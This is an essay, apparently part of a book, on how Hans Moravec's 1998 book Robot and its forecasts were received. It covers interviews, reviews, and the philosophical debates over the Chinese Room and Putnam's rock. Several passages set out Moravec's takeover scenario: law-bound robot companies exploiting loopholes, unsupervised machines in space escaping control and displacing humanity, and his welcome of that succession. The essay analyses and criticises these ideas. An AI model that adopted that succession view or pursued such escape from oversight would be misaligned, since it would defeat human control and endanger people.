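Platt pointed out that the programs meant to make the companies obey the law would also make them compete. He asked whether they would look for loopholes, as businesses do now, and whether robots might steal from each other and cheat on their taxes. Moravec replied that some malfunction could always produce a rogue corporation, but that law-abiding companies would then suppress it economically, or physically if necessary. Antitrust clauses would also force companies to split up before they grew dangerously large. Platt saw this as a second set of rules for robots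 that had broken the first, and thought the system still looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people designed it, and he thought writing these laws would be "the most important thing humanity ever does".

Platt had asked about loopholes, but Moravec answered about malfunctions. A malfunction affects one company, while a loophole is open to every company with the same law in its program, including those that are supposed to act as police, and competition rewards whichever uses it first. Moravec's answer still has some merit, because human societies also need police to deal with people who break the law, and many have lasted for centuries.

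Suppose there are 100 companies, each with a 5 percent chance of going wrong. If their faults are independent, about five will go wrong, and the other 95 can deal with them. If they all share one faulty law, there is a 5 percent chance that all 100 will go wrong, leaving no honest company to deal with the rest. Moravec's robots would be especially prone to shared faults, because he expected them to pass skills to one another as easily as people send a program over a network. Breaking up large companies would not help much, since it would create more competitors and so more pressure to cheat.

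Careful design is a better answer, but Moravec only said that it was needed. He did not tell Platt how anyone would test the laws, or who would fix them once the companies understood them better than the people who wrote them. He also described how people could lose control despite his police and antitrust clauses, even if no company cheated. Companies would move factories and dangerous research into space, where materials are plentiful and there are no regulations. If one of them went out of business, its research division would carry on unsupervised as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The machines in space would compete, improve and spread until they wanted the Earth as well. Moravec did not think humanity would last long after that, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

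Losing control of the machines did not worry Moravec, because he had never meant people to stay in charge for good. Platt treated the loss of control as a failure of the system, while Moravec compared it to children taking over from their parents. He expected the machines to keep many human values and to be interested in people as their ancestors, as people are in the origins of life. But that interest would not necessarily protect people, since biologists who study the origins of life do not feel obliged to leave room for bacteria. Moravec also expected the machines to re-create people in a simulation, but this would comfort only someone who already accepts pattern identity.

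When Platt asked about the rights of people who did not want any of this, Moravec said that they would "get used to it". He added that nobody would force them, because the robots would be for sale and each customer could decide whether to buy one. But a person who buys a robot to clean the house has not agreed to human extinction, and a neighbor who refuses to buy one would go extinct too. Moments earlier Moravec had said that "progress is inflicted on people" and that people like him were mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder, which suggests that he did not believe the public had the choice he was offering.

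Platt also asked whether Moravec expected too much progress in a few decades. Moravec admitted that in the 1970s he had expected human equivalence by the mid-1980s, and that around 1978 he had put it twenty years away. More careful calculations had repeatedly pushed the date later. He gave his new projection a probability of at least 50 percent. He saw its first signs in European unemployment, which he put at about 15 percent and thought would never fall, though it did over the following decades. Platt questioned Moravec about danger and timing, and reported other people's complaints that the future he described had no place for art and would leave the unemployed without a purpose, but did not ask whether the person who woke up in the machine would be the same person as the patient.

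People argued again in 2025 and 2026, in much the same terms, about whether to welcome humanity's replacement. The computer scientist Richard Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession by digital minds or augmented humans was inevitable, and that people could choose whether to take pride in the machines as their offspring or be horrified. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) repeats a guest's account of a Silicon Valley dinner whose host celebrated being in the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, since people could now upload their minds instead. The philosopher Émile P. Torres was critical, arguing in Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025) that AI companies owed their existence "almost entirely" to bizarre utopian ideologies. The astronomer Milan Ćirković reviewed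 two books critical of such hopes in *The penalty of Adams* (2026) and objected to a "false symmetry between transhumanism and antihumanism", meaning between wanting to improve human beings and wanting to be rid of them. Moravec is hard to place in either category because he promised people better minds but also expected humans to disappear.

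## How newspapers and magazines reviewed Robot, 1998 to 1999

*Robot* went on sale in November 1998, and within a few months it had two rivals, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and *When Things Start to Think* by Neil Gershenfeld of the MIT Media Lab. *The New York Times* and other publications reviewed all three together, according to *Web links for "engineering everywhere"*, a January mailing-list post by Khare (1999). The philosopher Colin McGinn wrote the *Times* review, and Tech Monitor reported that the newspaper had judged Kurzweil's book the best of the "new crop". John Casti's *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left* (1999), in *Nature*, covered Kurzweil and Moravec.

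Moravec's list, *Book Reviews of ROBOT*, also has entries from *The Washington Post*, the *Houston Chronicle*, the nanotechnology newsletter *Foresight Update* and *Red Herring*, a magazine for technology investors. Peter D. Tillman reviewed the book in April 1999 for the webzine *Event Horizon*, according to the entry for *Robot* at Author Wars.

Reviewers who read the three books together tended to treat them as one argument, but the authors disagreed on important points. Robert Killheffer (1999) explained in *Fantasy & Science Fiction* that Kurzweil expected a machine with all of a person's mental abilities by 2029. Killheffer gave Moravec's date as 2050, although Moravec expected robots to reason like humans by about 2040. Kurzweil also thought that most people would have moved into machines by 2099. Moravec expected most people to stay on Earth in comfortable retirement while the machines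 left for space. Unlike Kurzweil's forecast, Moravec's therefore didn't require people to want mind transfer, only to buy robots.

Gershenfeld's aims were much more modest. He wanted to build computers into everyday objects such as shoes, and the writer David Bennahum thought he was after "better digital butlers". Yet Gary Chapman wrote in the Los Angeles Times article *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* (1999) that all three authors expected people to download their thoughts into computers.

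Bennahum made his remark in *Slate*, in an exchange of letters with Jim Holt. Holt had already reviewed *Robot* for *Lingua Franca* in *Dr. Moravec's Cabinet of Wonders* (1998). The two men discussed Kurzweil and Gershenfeld but not Moravec. Bennahum accused Kurzweil of coming close to the "creepily genocidal", citing a remark about getting rid of traces of the old world. Moravec had written that robots could quickly displace people from existence, which would have been much better evidence for the charge.

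### A long retirement

Three trade magazines, which booksellers and librarians use to decide what to order, reviewed *Robot* around the time it came out. The reviewer for Publishers Weekly (1998) emphasized leisure, describing a future in which robots would do all essential manufacturing and grow all the food, and people would share the wealth. The reviewer also mentioned that the robots "may turn away from us in behavior and motive", but called this a "science fiction-like twist". It was one of Moravec's main predictions, since he thought the future belonged to "wild" machines.

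Kirkus Reviews (1998) correctly reported Moravec's prediction that people would have "a long and graceful era of retirement" before machines replaced them entirely, and added that he saw no problem with that. Its review of Mind Children ten years earlier had said that his robots would not take over. The 1998 reviewer recommended Robot especially to readers who feared unchecked scientific progress.

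Gilbert Taylor (1998), in the librarians' magazine *Booklist*, called Moravec "quite sanguine" about intelligent machines. He wrote that the machines would leave to colonize space and that Earth would become a nature refuge, but he did not say whether any people would live there. None of the three trade reviewers raised any of the five objections.

Platt (1998), in *Redundancy Has Its Virtues*, a short review for *Wired*, was equally cheerful about the end of work. He reported Moravec's argument that people would celebrate when machines made them redundant, because work was unknown before farming and industry and idleness is part of our heritage as hunter-gatherers. The argument is weak because, although hunter-gatherers may have had plenty of free time, their families went hungry if nobody hunted or gathered. People living on robot-funded pensions would have the free time without anyone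 depending on them, the loss of purpose that Waldrop had worried about in 1989.

In his 1995 profile, Platt got Moravec to agree that his system of law-abiding robot companies was unstable. Platt did not return to the problem in 1998. He wrote that by 2100 "rogue intelligences" would take drastic measures to increase their processing power, but he showed no alarm and raised none of the five objections.

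Christopher Dewdney, who had written his own book about a "transhuman era", explained the economics of retirement more fully in *We, robots?* (1999), his review for the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail*. He wrote that Moravec expected capitalism to end within a century because a company that pays its owners has less to spend on improving itself than a rival that pays nobody, and eventually loses to it. Governments would therefore have to tax the robot companies and give people pensions from birth. Killheffer, by contrast, complained that Moravec assumed American capitalism would last forever, even among superintelligent machines. Both reviewers had a point, because in Moravec's future the owners lose their income but the competition continues.

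That competition also threatens the pensions, because a company that pays taxes, like one that pays its owners, has less to spend on itself than a rival that does not. The law could bind every company equally on Earth, but Moravec expected companies to move into space, where one that escaped taxation could outgrow those paying for everybody's retirement. Dewdney did not notice this problem. The writer for The Futurist came a little closer to noticing it, pointing out that people would own the robot companies "only nominally".

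Dewdney did worry about Moravec's regulations, but for the machines' sake. He feared that "Moravec the authoritarian" had replaced the libertarian who wrote *Mind Children*, but was relieved to find that the rules were meant to get superintelligences into space, where they could compete and absorb one another freely. He noticed that a person who chose to become a machine would have to leave Earth too. He did not ask what would happen if the machines came back, though Moravec had warned that something from space eventually would. He raised none of the five objections, and treated doubts about machine consciousness as a mistake that "Luddites" would make.

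### Whether anyone would buy the robots

Dewdney called the 1990s an "anti-robot decade", in which cheap solar-powered lawn mowers sat unsold in warehouses across North America. He mentioned the mowers to show how stubbornly Moravec had kept believing in robots. But their failure to sell is also a reason to doubt Moravec's timing, because he expected sales of simple robots to encourage companies to build better ones.

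Rob Kling based an objection on demand. He had organized a symposium at Indiana University on March 6, 1999, subtitled "The End of Humanity?", which drew more than 300 people. Chapman, who reported on it, quoted Kling asking whether superintelligent machines "grow", "spring up" or come from companies. If companies build them, they will build what customers want. Chapman explained that manufacturers wanted robotic arms for limited tasks and had very little use for a general intelligence like HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This objection is mainly about when such machines would arrive, since demand might appear later.

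It applies less to Moravec than to Kurzweil. Moravec planned his four generations of robots around products that people might buy, and Killheffer credited him with seeing that machine intelligence needed practical uses. Moravec also had a commercial reason for making robots general, because a factory arm does one job for one customer, while a company could sell a single design of universal robot to millions of people for different jobs, as computer makers already did with computers. Companies have since found an enormous market for general-purpose AI, although they sell it mainly as software rather than as the household robots Moravec expected first.

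In *Interview with Hans Moravec* (November 1998), an interviewer for the website Robot Books.com pointed out that human-level robots had been forty years away in 1988 and were still forty years away. The interviewer asked whether they would turn out like fusion power, which "always seems to be 30 years in the future". Moravec replied that fusion now seemed only ten years away. He said that since 1995 one kind of experimental machine had gone from 1 percent to over 30 percent of the conditions required for net power.

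Ten years later, no fusion machine had produced net power. Moravec had reasoned about fusion much as he did about robots, by assuming that a quickly improving number would keep improving until it reached the goal. His forecast of computing power has been much more accurate, but the failure of his fusion forecast shows that rapid progress over a few years is weak evidence that the last part of a problem will be as easy as the first.

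Other writers were less demanding. *The Futurist*'s writer mentioned experts who thought human-level computers would take centuries, if they ever came, but did not name them or give their reasons. In *Emptying the Trash*, a full-page review for the weekly *NYPress*, Christine Walker (1999) wrote that the near-term forecasts in *Mind Children* had held up "pretty well", and she cited a small German robot vacuum cleaner as evidence that robots were "on schedule". Moravec, however, admitted in the preface to *Robot* that his forecast for cleaning robots had failed.

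Chapman also objected on grounds of feasibility. He repeated Searle's argument that computers only follow instructions while brains work with meaning, called it "devastating", and claimed that none of the recent books addressed it. Moravec had at least tried to address it in *Robot*, where, according to Easton, he answered nine objections, including the claim that machines lack the inner experience that would give meaning to their thoughts.

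Kling also complained that the authors ignored people's dependence on "dumb" systems. His example was the year 2000 problem. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of a year and might mistake 2000 for 1900. Chapman added that nobody knew how to make large, complex programs free of bugs. Neither man applied this to Moravec's plan for people to control robot companies by writing laws into their software. It is a serious difficulty for the plan, though, because an error in those laws could do far more damage than a wrong date.

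### Houseguests of the machines

In the last chapters of *Robot*, the machines convert the universe into thinking matter and run simulations of the past so realistic that people alive today might be living in one. Dewdney enjoyed this part and said it ended in the Omega Point, at which consciousness controls every particle in all possible universes. But GBurch1 (1998), another enthusiast, wrote in *Moravec's "Robot"*, a review posted to a mailing list for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology, that the closing physics was "a little out of place".

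However, these chapters contain part of Moravec's answer to what would become of ordinary people. He imagined that the machines would keep simulated humans on a simulated Earth as "valued houseguests of transcendent patrons". Walker quoted the passage and asked what such powerful machines would want with the tiny amount of data in a human mind. She pointed out that she hadn't consulted an amoeba or a chimpanzee while writing her article, and that she had no urge to replay an amoeba's memories. She expected the machines to discard unwanted data even more efficiently than computer users, who could already empty the trash with a click.

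Moravec could answer that keeping people would take up almost no space. In a passage Walker quoted, he estimated that the machines' cyberspace could hold a quadrillion individuals, each with a quadrillion times the capacity of a human mind. That is

10¹⁵ × 10¹⁵ = 10³⁰ human minds.

The six billion people alive in 1999 would fill less than one part in 10²⁰ of it. The machines would therefore not need to delete anyone to make room, but Walker's point about motive still stands, because they might not be interested in keeping people even if storing them took almost no space. A simulation also needs computing time, so the machines would have to keep choosing to run it. This is a danger objection, and it applies both to people who transfer their minds and to those who refuse, since both would depend on the goodwill of stronger minds.

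### People who refuse

Walker began her review, "I will live human and die human." She asked what would happen to people who refused to follow Moravec, which few other reviewers did, and summed up his rules as "evolve or die". She left out the pensions that would let people who stayed human live comfortably for some time. But her summary is fair about the long run, because Moravec did not expect the protected life on Earth to last.

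Walker gave no argument for staying human, and even listed humanity's faults, including disease, greed and violence. She did not dispute that machines could think or that a transferred mind would be the same person. But she could refuse the transfer without winning those arguments, just as a patient may turn down an operation without proving that it would do harm. In the future Moravec described, people would eventually lose that choice.

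She doubted that refusing would help. She wrote that the scientists at Los Alamos knew their work might be used for destruction but carried on because creating things makes people "feel like gods". In Chapman's article, Benjamin Kuipers, who chaired the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin, drew a different lesson from nuclear weapons. He considered artificial intelligence one of the greatest scientific challenges and thought people had a duty to investigate the mind. But knowing how to split atoms did not mean anyone should build an arsenal that could destroy life. Perhaps, he said, people should know about these issues in the way they know "not to touch a hot stove".

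History gives each of them some support. Governments did build the arsenals, but since the 1980s they have dismantled most of the warheads. Superintelligent machines would be harder to give up than warheads because they might resist.

Killheffer argued against robots succeeding humans at greater length than any other reviewer, although he had spent years debating people who denied that machines could have minds, and had cheered for Deep Blue against Kasparov. He accepted that Moravec's robots were technically feasible. His doubts about timing were mainly about Kurzweil's predictions, which depended on brain research and nanotechnology keeping pace with computers. Yet *Robot* gave him the same panic he had felt when he worked out that he had time to read only four or five thousand more books before he died.

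Killheffer's reaction counts against Easton's explanation of why Moravec upset people. In his April 1999 review in *Analog*, which reused material from his shelved review of *Mind Age*, Easton wrote that science fiction readers had met these ideas before and found them enchanting, while others found them terrifying. Killheffer knew the same fiction and pointed out that its writers almost always side with the humans, citing *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. Easton described robots "programmed to be happy slaves", whose descendants would include predators that consumed anything too weak to escape. He didn't object to the slavery or the predators, and he raised none of the five objections.

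Killheffer was not sure whether his resistance was just sentimentality. He leaned toward thinking it was justified, arguing that no species should accept extinction "without a fight". This restates his feeling without giving a reason, and Moravec would reply that humanity survives in its mechanical children. Killheffer also mourned the lost dream of humans spreading through the galaxy. Moravec offered people a way to go, as Exes, but Killheffer wanted biological humans to make the journey. He did not discuss the objection to pattern identity, that a person might not survive the change.

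Killheffer made a better argument when he asked both authors, "Why would we ever choose a future like this?" He thought Kurzweil gave too little credit to people's power to choose which technologies they use. If most people decline to move into machines, Kurzweil's prediction for 2099 fails. Moravec's prediction that robots would succeed humans could still come true even if nobody volunteered for mind transfer. To prevent that, people would have to stop buying or building robots while the robots were still useful and fairly harmless. Killheffer thought they might, and that Moravec's own book might "plant the seeds of mistrust". Readers who believed Moravec's prediction could try to stop it from coming true.

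Killheffer contrasted Moravec with Arthur C. Clarke, the novelist who helped create HAL, whose collected essays he reviewed in the same column. He admired Clarke for asking why people should want a technology as well as whether they could build it. But he was puzzled to find that in 1962 Clarke had been as resigned as Moravec to humans being replaced, asking why a species should expect to be immortal when no individual is. Clarke's comparison is a poor reason to welcome succession, since few people take the certainty of death as a reason to die sooner.

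Killheffer ended his discussion of *Robot* by suggesting that people might build the robots and still keep them from "shoving us out of the driver's seat". He did not say how. Moravec expected his own safeguards only to delay a takeover by the machines.

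## Philosophers against Robot, 1998 to 1999

Killheffer had no trouble believing that a robot could have a mind. Colin McGinn, a philosopher at Rutgers University, thought nobody had good grounds to believe it. *The New York Times* published "Hello, HAL", his joint review of Moravec, Kurzweil and Gershenfeld, on January 3, 1999. (Some reposts date it to November, but *Book Reviews of ROBOT* has the January date, and Moravec answered the review four days later.)

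McGinn did not dispute the authors' forecasts of computing power, but he objected to the conclusions they drew from them. According to Tech Monitor, he complained that all three books relied too much on the Turing test, and that their authors assumed people could build a conscious machine while knowing very little about how the brain produces consciousness. More powerful computers would not remove that ignorance, and McGinn had reasons to think it might be permanent. Prospect's *Brains, minds and books* describes his view that the way humans are made prevents them from understanding how conscious states depend on brain states.

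Not understanding consciousness is a weaker obstacle to building a conscious machine than McGinn suggested, because people can make things they do not understand. Conscious brains evolved without anyone understanding how they work, and Moravec planned to follow roughly the same route. If McGinn was right, engineers might build a conscious machine and never be able to tell. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have built one, but it does not rule out such a machine.

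### The Turing test

Alan Turing described his test in the October 1950 issue of the philosophical quarterly *Mind*, in a 28-page paper that readers recognized as a landmark almost at once, according to The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test*. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and then has to decide which is which. The judge may ask for a sonnet, a sum or a chess move, and the machine tries to pass for the human. Turing expected that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

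McGinn dismissed the test as "just an application of behaviorism", a theory that even psychologists had given up. Behaviorists of this kind hold that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. The theory has trouble with actors who groan when they are not in pain and with paralyzed patients who may be in pain but don't groan.

But someone can trust the test without being a behaviorist. Doctors use thermometers to detect fever without believing that a fever is a thermometer reading. Similarly, a judge can treat good conversation as evidence of a mind without believing that a mind consists of conversation. McGinn's charge applies only to people who treat passing the test as proof of a mind, which is how Searle described the supporters of strong AI in The New York Review of Books in 1982.

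The evidence is also weaker for a machine than for a person, because engineers may have built the machine to look human. In 1981, Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that stores a sensible reply for every stage of every possible conversation of a fixed length and looks up what to type next. It would pass the test without any intelligence. Nobody could build it, because a judge typing only 100 characters on a 50-key keyboard could produce 50¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁷⁰, different messages, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. So any real machine that passes must do something cleverer than look up answers, though it need not feel anything.

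Moravec's own position was stranger than behaviorism. In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (1998), an essay that shares wording with the last chapter of *Robot*, he granted that people can always interpret a mechanism, even a human brain, as mindless, but held that they can also interpret it as having a mind and that neither interpretation is wrong. He recommended treating a robot as having a mind when it acts as though it has feelings, because people would usually get on better with it.

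### The Chinese Room

McGinn's other argument was the Chinese Room, which Searle had published in 1980. According to Moravec's *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*, McGinn called it "devastating". Chapman used the same word in the *Los Angeles Times*.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself alone in a room with a computer program written out as rules he can follow. People outside pass in written questions in Chinese. He identifies the characters by their shapes, follows the rules, and passes out other characters. If the program is good enough, his answers look exactly like a native speaker's, and the people outside conclude that somebody in the room understands Chinese. Searle still understands none of it, even though he has done everything a computer does when it runs the program. So a computer does not understand Chinese just by running the program either.

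The room passes the Turing test, so if Searle is right, a machine can pass without understanding anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that he drew a narrow conclusion, that programming a computer cannot give it real understanding of language, and a broader one about the theory that human minds are computational. The narrow conclusion alone would defeat mind transfer, because Moravec's patient ends up as a program.

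Moravec replied that computer scientists find the argument absurd. He wrote that the man in the room is only "a cog in a vast paper machine" and that the understanding would lie in the changing pattern of symbols on billions of scratch notes. Philosophers call this the systems reply. After Searle's 1982 essay, a letter in The New York Review of Books had defended it as a simple "distinction of levels". Kurzweil made the same point in 1999 by observing that he understood English but none of his neurons did.

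Searle gave two answers to the systems reply. In 1980 he asked readers to suppose that the man memorizes all the rules and does the work in his head. The man is then the whole system, and he still understands no Chinese. A defender of the systems reply can say that the man's head then contains a second mind, whose thoughts he cannot access. In his 1999 answer to Kurzweil, Searle argued that the man has no way to get from syntax (the shapes of the symbols and the rules for moving them) to semantics (what the symbols mean), and that if the man has no way, neither does the whole computer.

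The systems reply is a sound objection to Searle's argument, because the man's ignorance does not show that nothing in the room understands. But the reply does not prove that the room understands, and Moravec still had to explain where the meaning comes from. He pointed out that the same pattern in a computer's memory can at different times be a number, a piece of text, a pressure in a weather simulation, or a belief in a robot. In most of these cases a programmer or a user decides what the pattern means, as Searle believed.

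Moravec's work with robots suggested a better answer, though he did not use it in his letters about McGinn and Searle. A robot's symbol for a chair is connected to the chair through a camera, and it changes when somebody moves the chair. Searle had argued in 1980 that a robot's camera would only send the man in the Chinese room more meaningless symbols. But the connection still helps explain why the symbol is about a chair and not about something else. Searle wrote in 1999 that Deep Blue's symbols could just as well stand for baseball plays or dance steps. This is plausible for Deep Blue, which never touched a chessboard, but much less plausible for a robot that uses its symbols to steer around furniture.

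### Fifty thousand years per second

He offered a number instead. Each second of intelligent conversation, he wrote, would take the man perhaps 50,000 years of work. He did not show the calculation, and his own estimates give a different result. In *Robot* he valued the brain at 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second. If a second of conversation requires a full second of the brain's work, and the man carries out one instruction per second without ever sleeping, he needs

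100,000,000,000,000 seconds ÷ 31,600,000 seconds per year ≈ 3.2 million years.

He would have to carry out about 63 instructions every second to finish in 50,000 years. Yet Moravec rated people at less than one instruction per second (a millionth of a MIPS) for general-purpose calculation. At one instruction per second, even the estimate in *Mind Children*, which is a tenth as large, gives about 320,000 years.

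The figure is correct if conversation uses only about one sixtieth of the brain's power, or 1.6 trillion instructions per second. Moravec may have assumed something like this, since he guessed that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he did not say so. Kurzweil wrote that the man would spend "millions of years" following the program, which is closer to what Moravec's estimate of the brain's power implies.

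A larger estimate of the man's working time would have helped Moravec's argument. As the room's work grows, the man's part in any one thought shrinks, and we can infer less about the whole room from his ignorance. But this only explains why people's intuitions about the room may be unreliable. Searle answered Kurzweil that he had never supposed a man could really carry out the steps. He claimed that no amount of symbol shuffling constitutes understanding, and an estimate of the man's working time cannot refute that.

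### Searle's review of Kurzweil

Searle's "I Married a Computer", in the April 8, 1999 issue of The New York Review of Books, reviewed Kurzweil's book, but Moravec replied because most of the review applied to him too. For the sake of argument, Searle accepted all of Kurzweil's predictions about computing power and what computers would do, but he thought these successes were irrelevant to consciousness.

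Searle's main example was Deep Blue. The machine examined 200 million positions per second, and its programmers claimed it scored them on about 8,000 factors. Searle imagined a "Chess Room", in which a man who does not know how to play chess follows a rule book, exchanges meaningless symbols with people outside, and wins. Searle argued that because the man does not understand chess, Deep Blue did not either. He thought the real contest had been between Kasparov and a team of engineers.

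Searle accused Kurzweil of confusing a simulation with the real thing. A perfect computer simulation of a stomach will not digest a pizza, he argued, so there is no reason to expect a perfect simulation of a brain to be conscious. The comparison is persuasive only if consciousness is like digestion. A simulated calculator produces correct sums, and believers in strong AI think the mind is more like the calculator. Kurzweil replied that a properly designed artificial stomach could digest the pizza. Searle had already restated his view that hardware without neurons could be conscious if it had the brain's causal powers. On that view, a patient could stay conscious after a surgeon replaced neurons with working artificial parts, but not after becoming software.

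Searle's deeper argument was that computation depends on an observer. Molecules exist whether or not anyone thinks about them, but a piece of paper is a dollar bill only because people treat it as one. He thought computation was like the dollar bill. The voltages in a circuit rise and fall on their own, but they add 2 and 2 only because someone has decided which voltages stand for which numbers.

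Moravec thought Searle had not taken his reasoning far enough. In *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, Moravec (1999) observed that people attribute many abilities to one another, including the ability to attribute things. A machine with that ability could attribute beliefs and feelings to itself without an outside observer. As it stands, the argument is circular. If the machine can attribute things only because an observer interprets it that way, its attributions to itself also depend on the observer. If it can do so by itself, something about the machine does not depend on interpretation, and Moravec needed to identify what that is.

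Searle also questioned whether the person survives, which reviewers of *Robot* rarely did. He asked which one would really be him if his program ran on new hardware while his old body was still alive. He also asked who would get to vote, who would own the house and whom his spouse would be married to if he made a million copies of himself. Moravec did not mention these questions in his letter, though he had answered the first in *Mind Children*, where he said that both are the original person until their experiences diverge. That answer follows from pattern identity, but it does not settle which copy would own the house. Searle raised no objection about timing, danger or the desirability of succession. The accounts of McGinn's review mention only his doubts about feasibility.

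Moravec's two letters probably never reached print. His *Publications* lists both among his "informal reports" without naming a place of publication, though it does name one for his letter to Penrose. On May 20, The New York Review of Books printed a letter from Kurzweil and a reply from Searle, but nothing from Moravec. The publication date of March 25, 1999, given in a note to *Letter from Hans Moravec*, the copy Kurzweil's website posted in 2001, is probably wrong. Moravec's list gives that date for the letter itself, and the magazine could hardly have printed a reply to its April 8 issue two weeks before that issue's date. The only evidence that the *Times* didn't print the other letter is that Moravec recorded no printing.

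### Holt's waterfall

Months earlier, in *Lingua Franca*, Holt wrote that he thought Moravec had written two books in one, a sober account of robotics and a "lotus-eating exercise" in speculation. He considered the forecast of humanlike robots by 2040 part of the speculation and had "the gravest doubts" about it. He wrote that robotics had made little progress, partly because even a trivial everyday inference may draw on background knowledge from the whole of human culture. If a programmer tries to write it all down, the number of interactions between facts explodes. He also asked how anyone could profit from a robot that does everything a human can, when unskilled labor already produces humans cheaply.

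The joke is good, but it is a poor forecast because a human worker takes about twenty years to raise and then expects wages, while a company can train one robot and copy its skills to all the others, as Moravec explained in his preview of *Robot*. The problem of background knowledge was more serious in 1998. Programmers never wrote all of that knowledge down, but language models later learned much of it from text.

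Holt then turned to functionalism, which he said had "fallen into disrepute". This was an exaggeration, since philosophers such as Daniel Dennett were still defending it. But one of its founders, Hilary Putnam, had since rejected it, and Holt borrowed Putnam's argument.

Putnam's argument starts from the fact that everything keeps changing. A rock warms in the sun and its atoms shift, so it is never in exactly the same state twice. To show that the rock is running a simple program that blinks a lamp on and off, someone could record the rock's state every minute and then write a codebook.

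| Time | State of the rock | What the codebook calls it |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | *r*₁ | On |
| 12:01 | *r*₂ | Off |
| 12:02 | *r*₃ | On |
| 12:03 | *r*₄ | Off |

According to the codebook, the rock has gone through every state of the program in the right order. A longer codebook would work the same way for a program with trillions of states. So if a mind is just the right program running, the rock has a mind, and so does the waterfall in Holt's example. Holt concluded that anyone unwilling to call waterfalls conscious should give up the idea that computation alone creates minds.

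He noticed that Moravec "would rather attribute consciousness to waterfalls". McGinn found the last chapter of *Robot* "bizarre and incomprehensible". In it, Moravec argued that a simulated person has experiences whether or not anyone outside can decode the simulation. He reasoned that no rule limits how complicated the decoding can be, and that some table will always translate any changing object into any series of events, so the jostling of atoms in a rock can be read as a self-aware mind. Moravec thought such minds were real to themselves, though people would probably never find them. He called his position Platonism, after Plato's view that mathematical objects exist independently of the physical world. On this view, a mind is an abstract pattern, and a brain, a robot or a book is only a way of looking at it.

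In *Existence as Ascription*, Moravec (1999) supported this with a story. An experimenter builds a conscious program and a box that translates its signals into speech. The experimenter then dies and the box is destroyed, but the computer keeps running. Years later somebody rebuilds the box from old notes, and the program gives a long account of its life in the meantime. Moravec concluded that the program had been observing itself throughout, and that once we accept minds nobody has noticed, we allow for every possible interpretation that contains a mind.

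The story is convincing, but the conclusion does not follow. The forgotten computer was doing something definite while nobody watched, and the new box reveals it. The codebook for the rock doesn't reveal anything the rock was doing, because whoever wrote it had to decide in advance what the rock would be thinking.

### What the rock would have done

David Chalmers, who had argued in 1995 that silicon could be conscious, answered Putnam in 1996. He argued that a program determines what would have happened under other conditions as well as the states that occur on one run. Suppose the lamp program has a rule that the lamp stays on while someone holds down a button. Nobody touched the button between 12:00 and 12:03, so the codebook has no entry for it. If somebody had pressed it, the rock would not have done what the program requires, except by luck. The same is true of a mind, since a person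 who answers a question about the weather would have answered differently if asked about dinner, which a recording of the first answer cannot do.

Moravec had anticipated this objection. He conceded that people can interact with a running simulation but not with a film. But a book can offer alternatives, as in the old teaching texts that told readers to turn to page 56 if they answered A and page 79 if they answered B. He claimed that any interactive mechanism, even a human being, is mathematically equivalent to a script with a response for every possible history of inputs. Such a script is Ned Block's lookup machine. Block had invented it as an example of something with no intelligence, but Moravec accepted it as another view of a mind.

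Chalmers himself found that the requirement about other inputs is not quite enough. One simple kind of program treats the whole machine as being in a single undivided state at a time. With the right codebook, an object can satisfy even the stronger conditions for such a program if it has something that works as a clock, a part that can be set in different ways like a dial, and a trace of whatever has happened to it. Rocks may well meet this description, since they age and keep scratches.

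But Chalmers argued that this is the wrong way to describe a program that might be a mind. Such a program has a great many parts, and definite rules determine how the state of each depends on the states of the others. An object runs the program only if it has separate physical parts that affect one another in the same way. A computer meets this condition because changing one memory cell alters what other cells do next, as the program specifies, and a brain meets it with neurons. A rock's atoms also affect one another, but there is no reason to expect their connections to match those of a mind.

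This resolves Holt's dilemma, because a functionalist can hold that the right computation produces a mind and still deny that waterfalls have one. Moravec could have defended conscious robots this way without also defending the idea that rocks are conscious. The same point supplies what was missing from his reply to Searle, because the causal connections among a machine's parts exist whether or not anyone interprets them. It does not prove that a machine with the right connections would feel anything, and Searle would still deny that it would.

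Moravec's examples support Chalmers's position better than his own. In both letters he compared rock minds to the worlds that video game players find in the motions of particles in silicon chips. But when a player moves the joystick, the chips respond correctly to a move that nobody wrote down beforehand. Moravec also compared the set of all interpretations to a library containing every possible book. The library holds no information, he wrote, because a reader has to choose every letter of a book to find it. By the same reasoning, whoever writes the codebook supplies the rock's thoughts.

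*Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, a later forum post, rejects such examples on grounds of computational complexity. Arithmetic illustrates the general idea. A calculator can give its owner the product of two large numbers that the owner has never multiplied, but to read the product off a rock, the owner must first work it out and then write a codebook that gives the right answer.

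Moravec rightly insisted that counterintuitive implications do not refute an idea, but some of his theory's implications undermine the rest of his case. If every possible mind already exists as an abstract pattern, the patient on the operating table does not need the surgeon, because a continuation of the patient's thoughts exists somewhere whatever happens to the brain. The operation would mainly benefit friends who want to keep talking to the patient. Moravec also wrote that people who shut suffering individuals inside a sealed simulation, or even a secure physical enclosure, are "not necessarily more wicked" than novelists, since the suffering exists anyway. He thought the main moral risk was that tortured minds might escape, but most readers will find it easier to reject the theory than to accept these conclusions.

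Holt raised doubts about timing and feasibility, but he said nothing about danger and did not ask whether the person in the computer would be the same person as the original. He even regretted that he would probably die before anyone could download him.

### Machines that feel nothing

None of these arguments shows that machines won't displace people. Searle assumed that computers would do everything their admirers predicted, and McGinn did not challenge the forecasts of their power. A company can choose between an accountant and a program by checking whether the accounts are right, without settling whether the program understands them. Only a view like Penrose's, that computers cannot even match what conscious brains do, would imply that people stay in charge.

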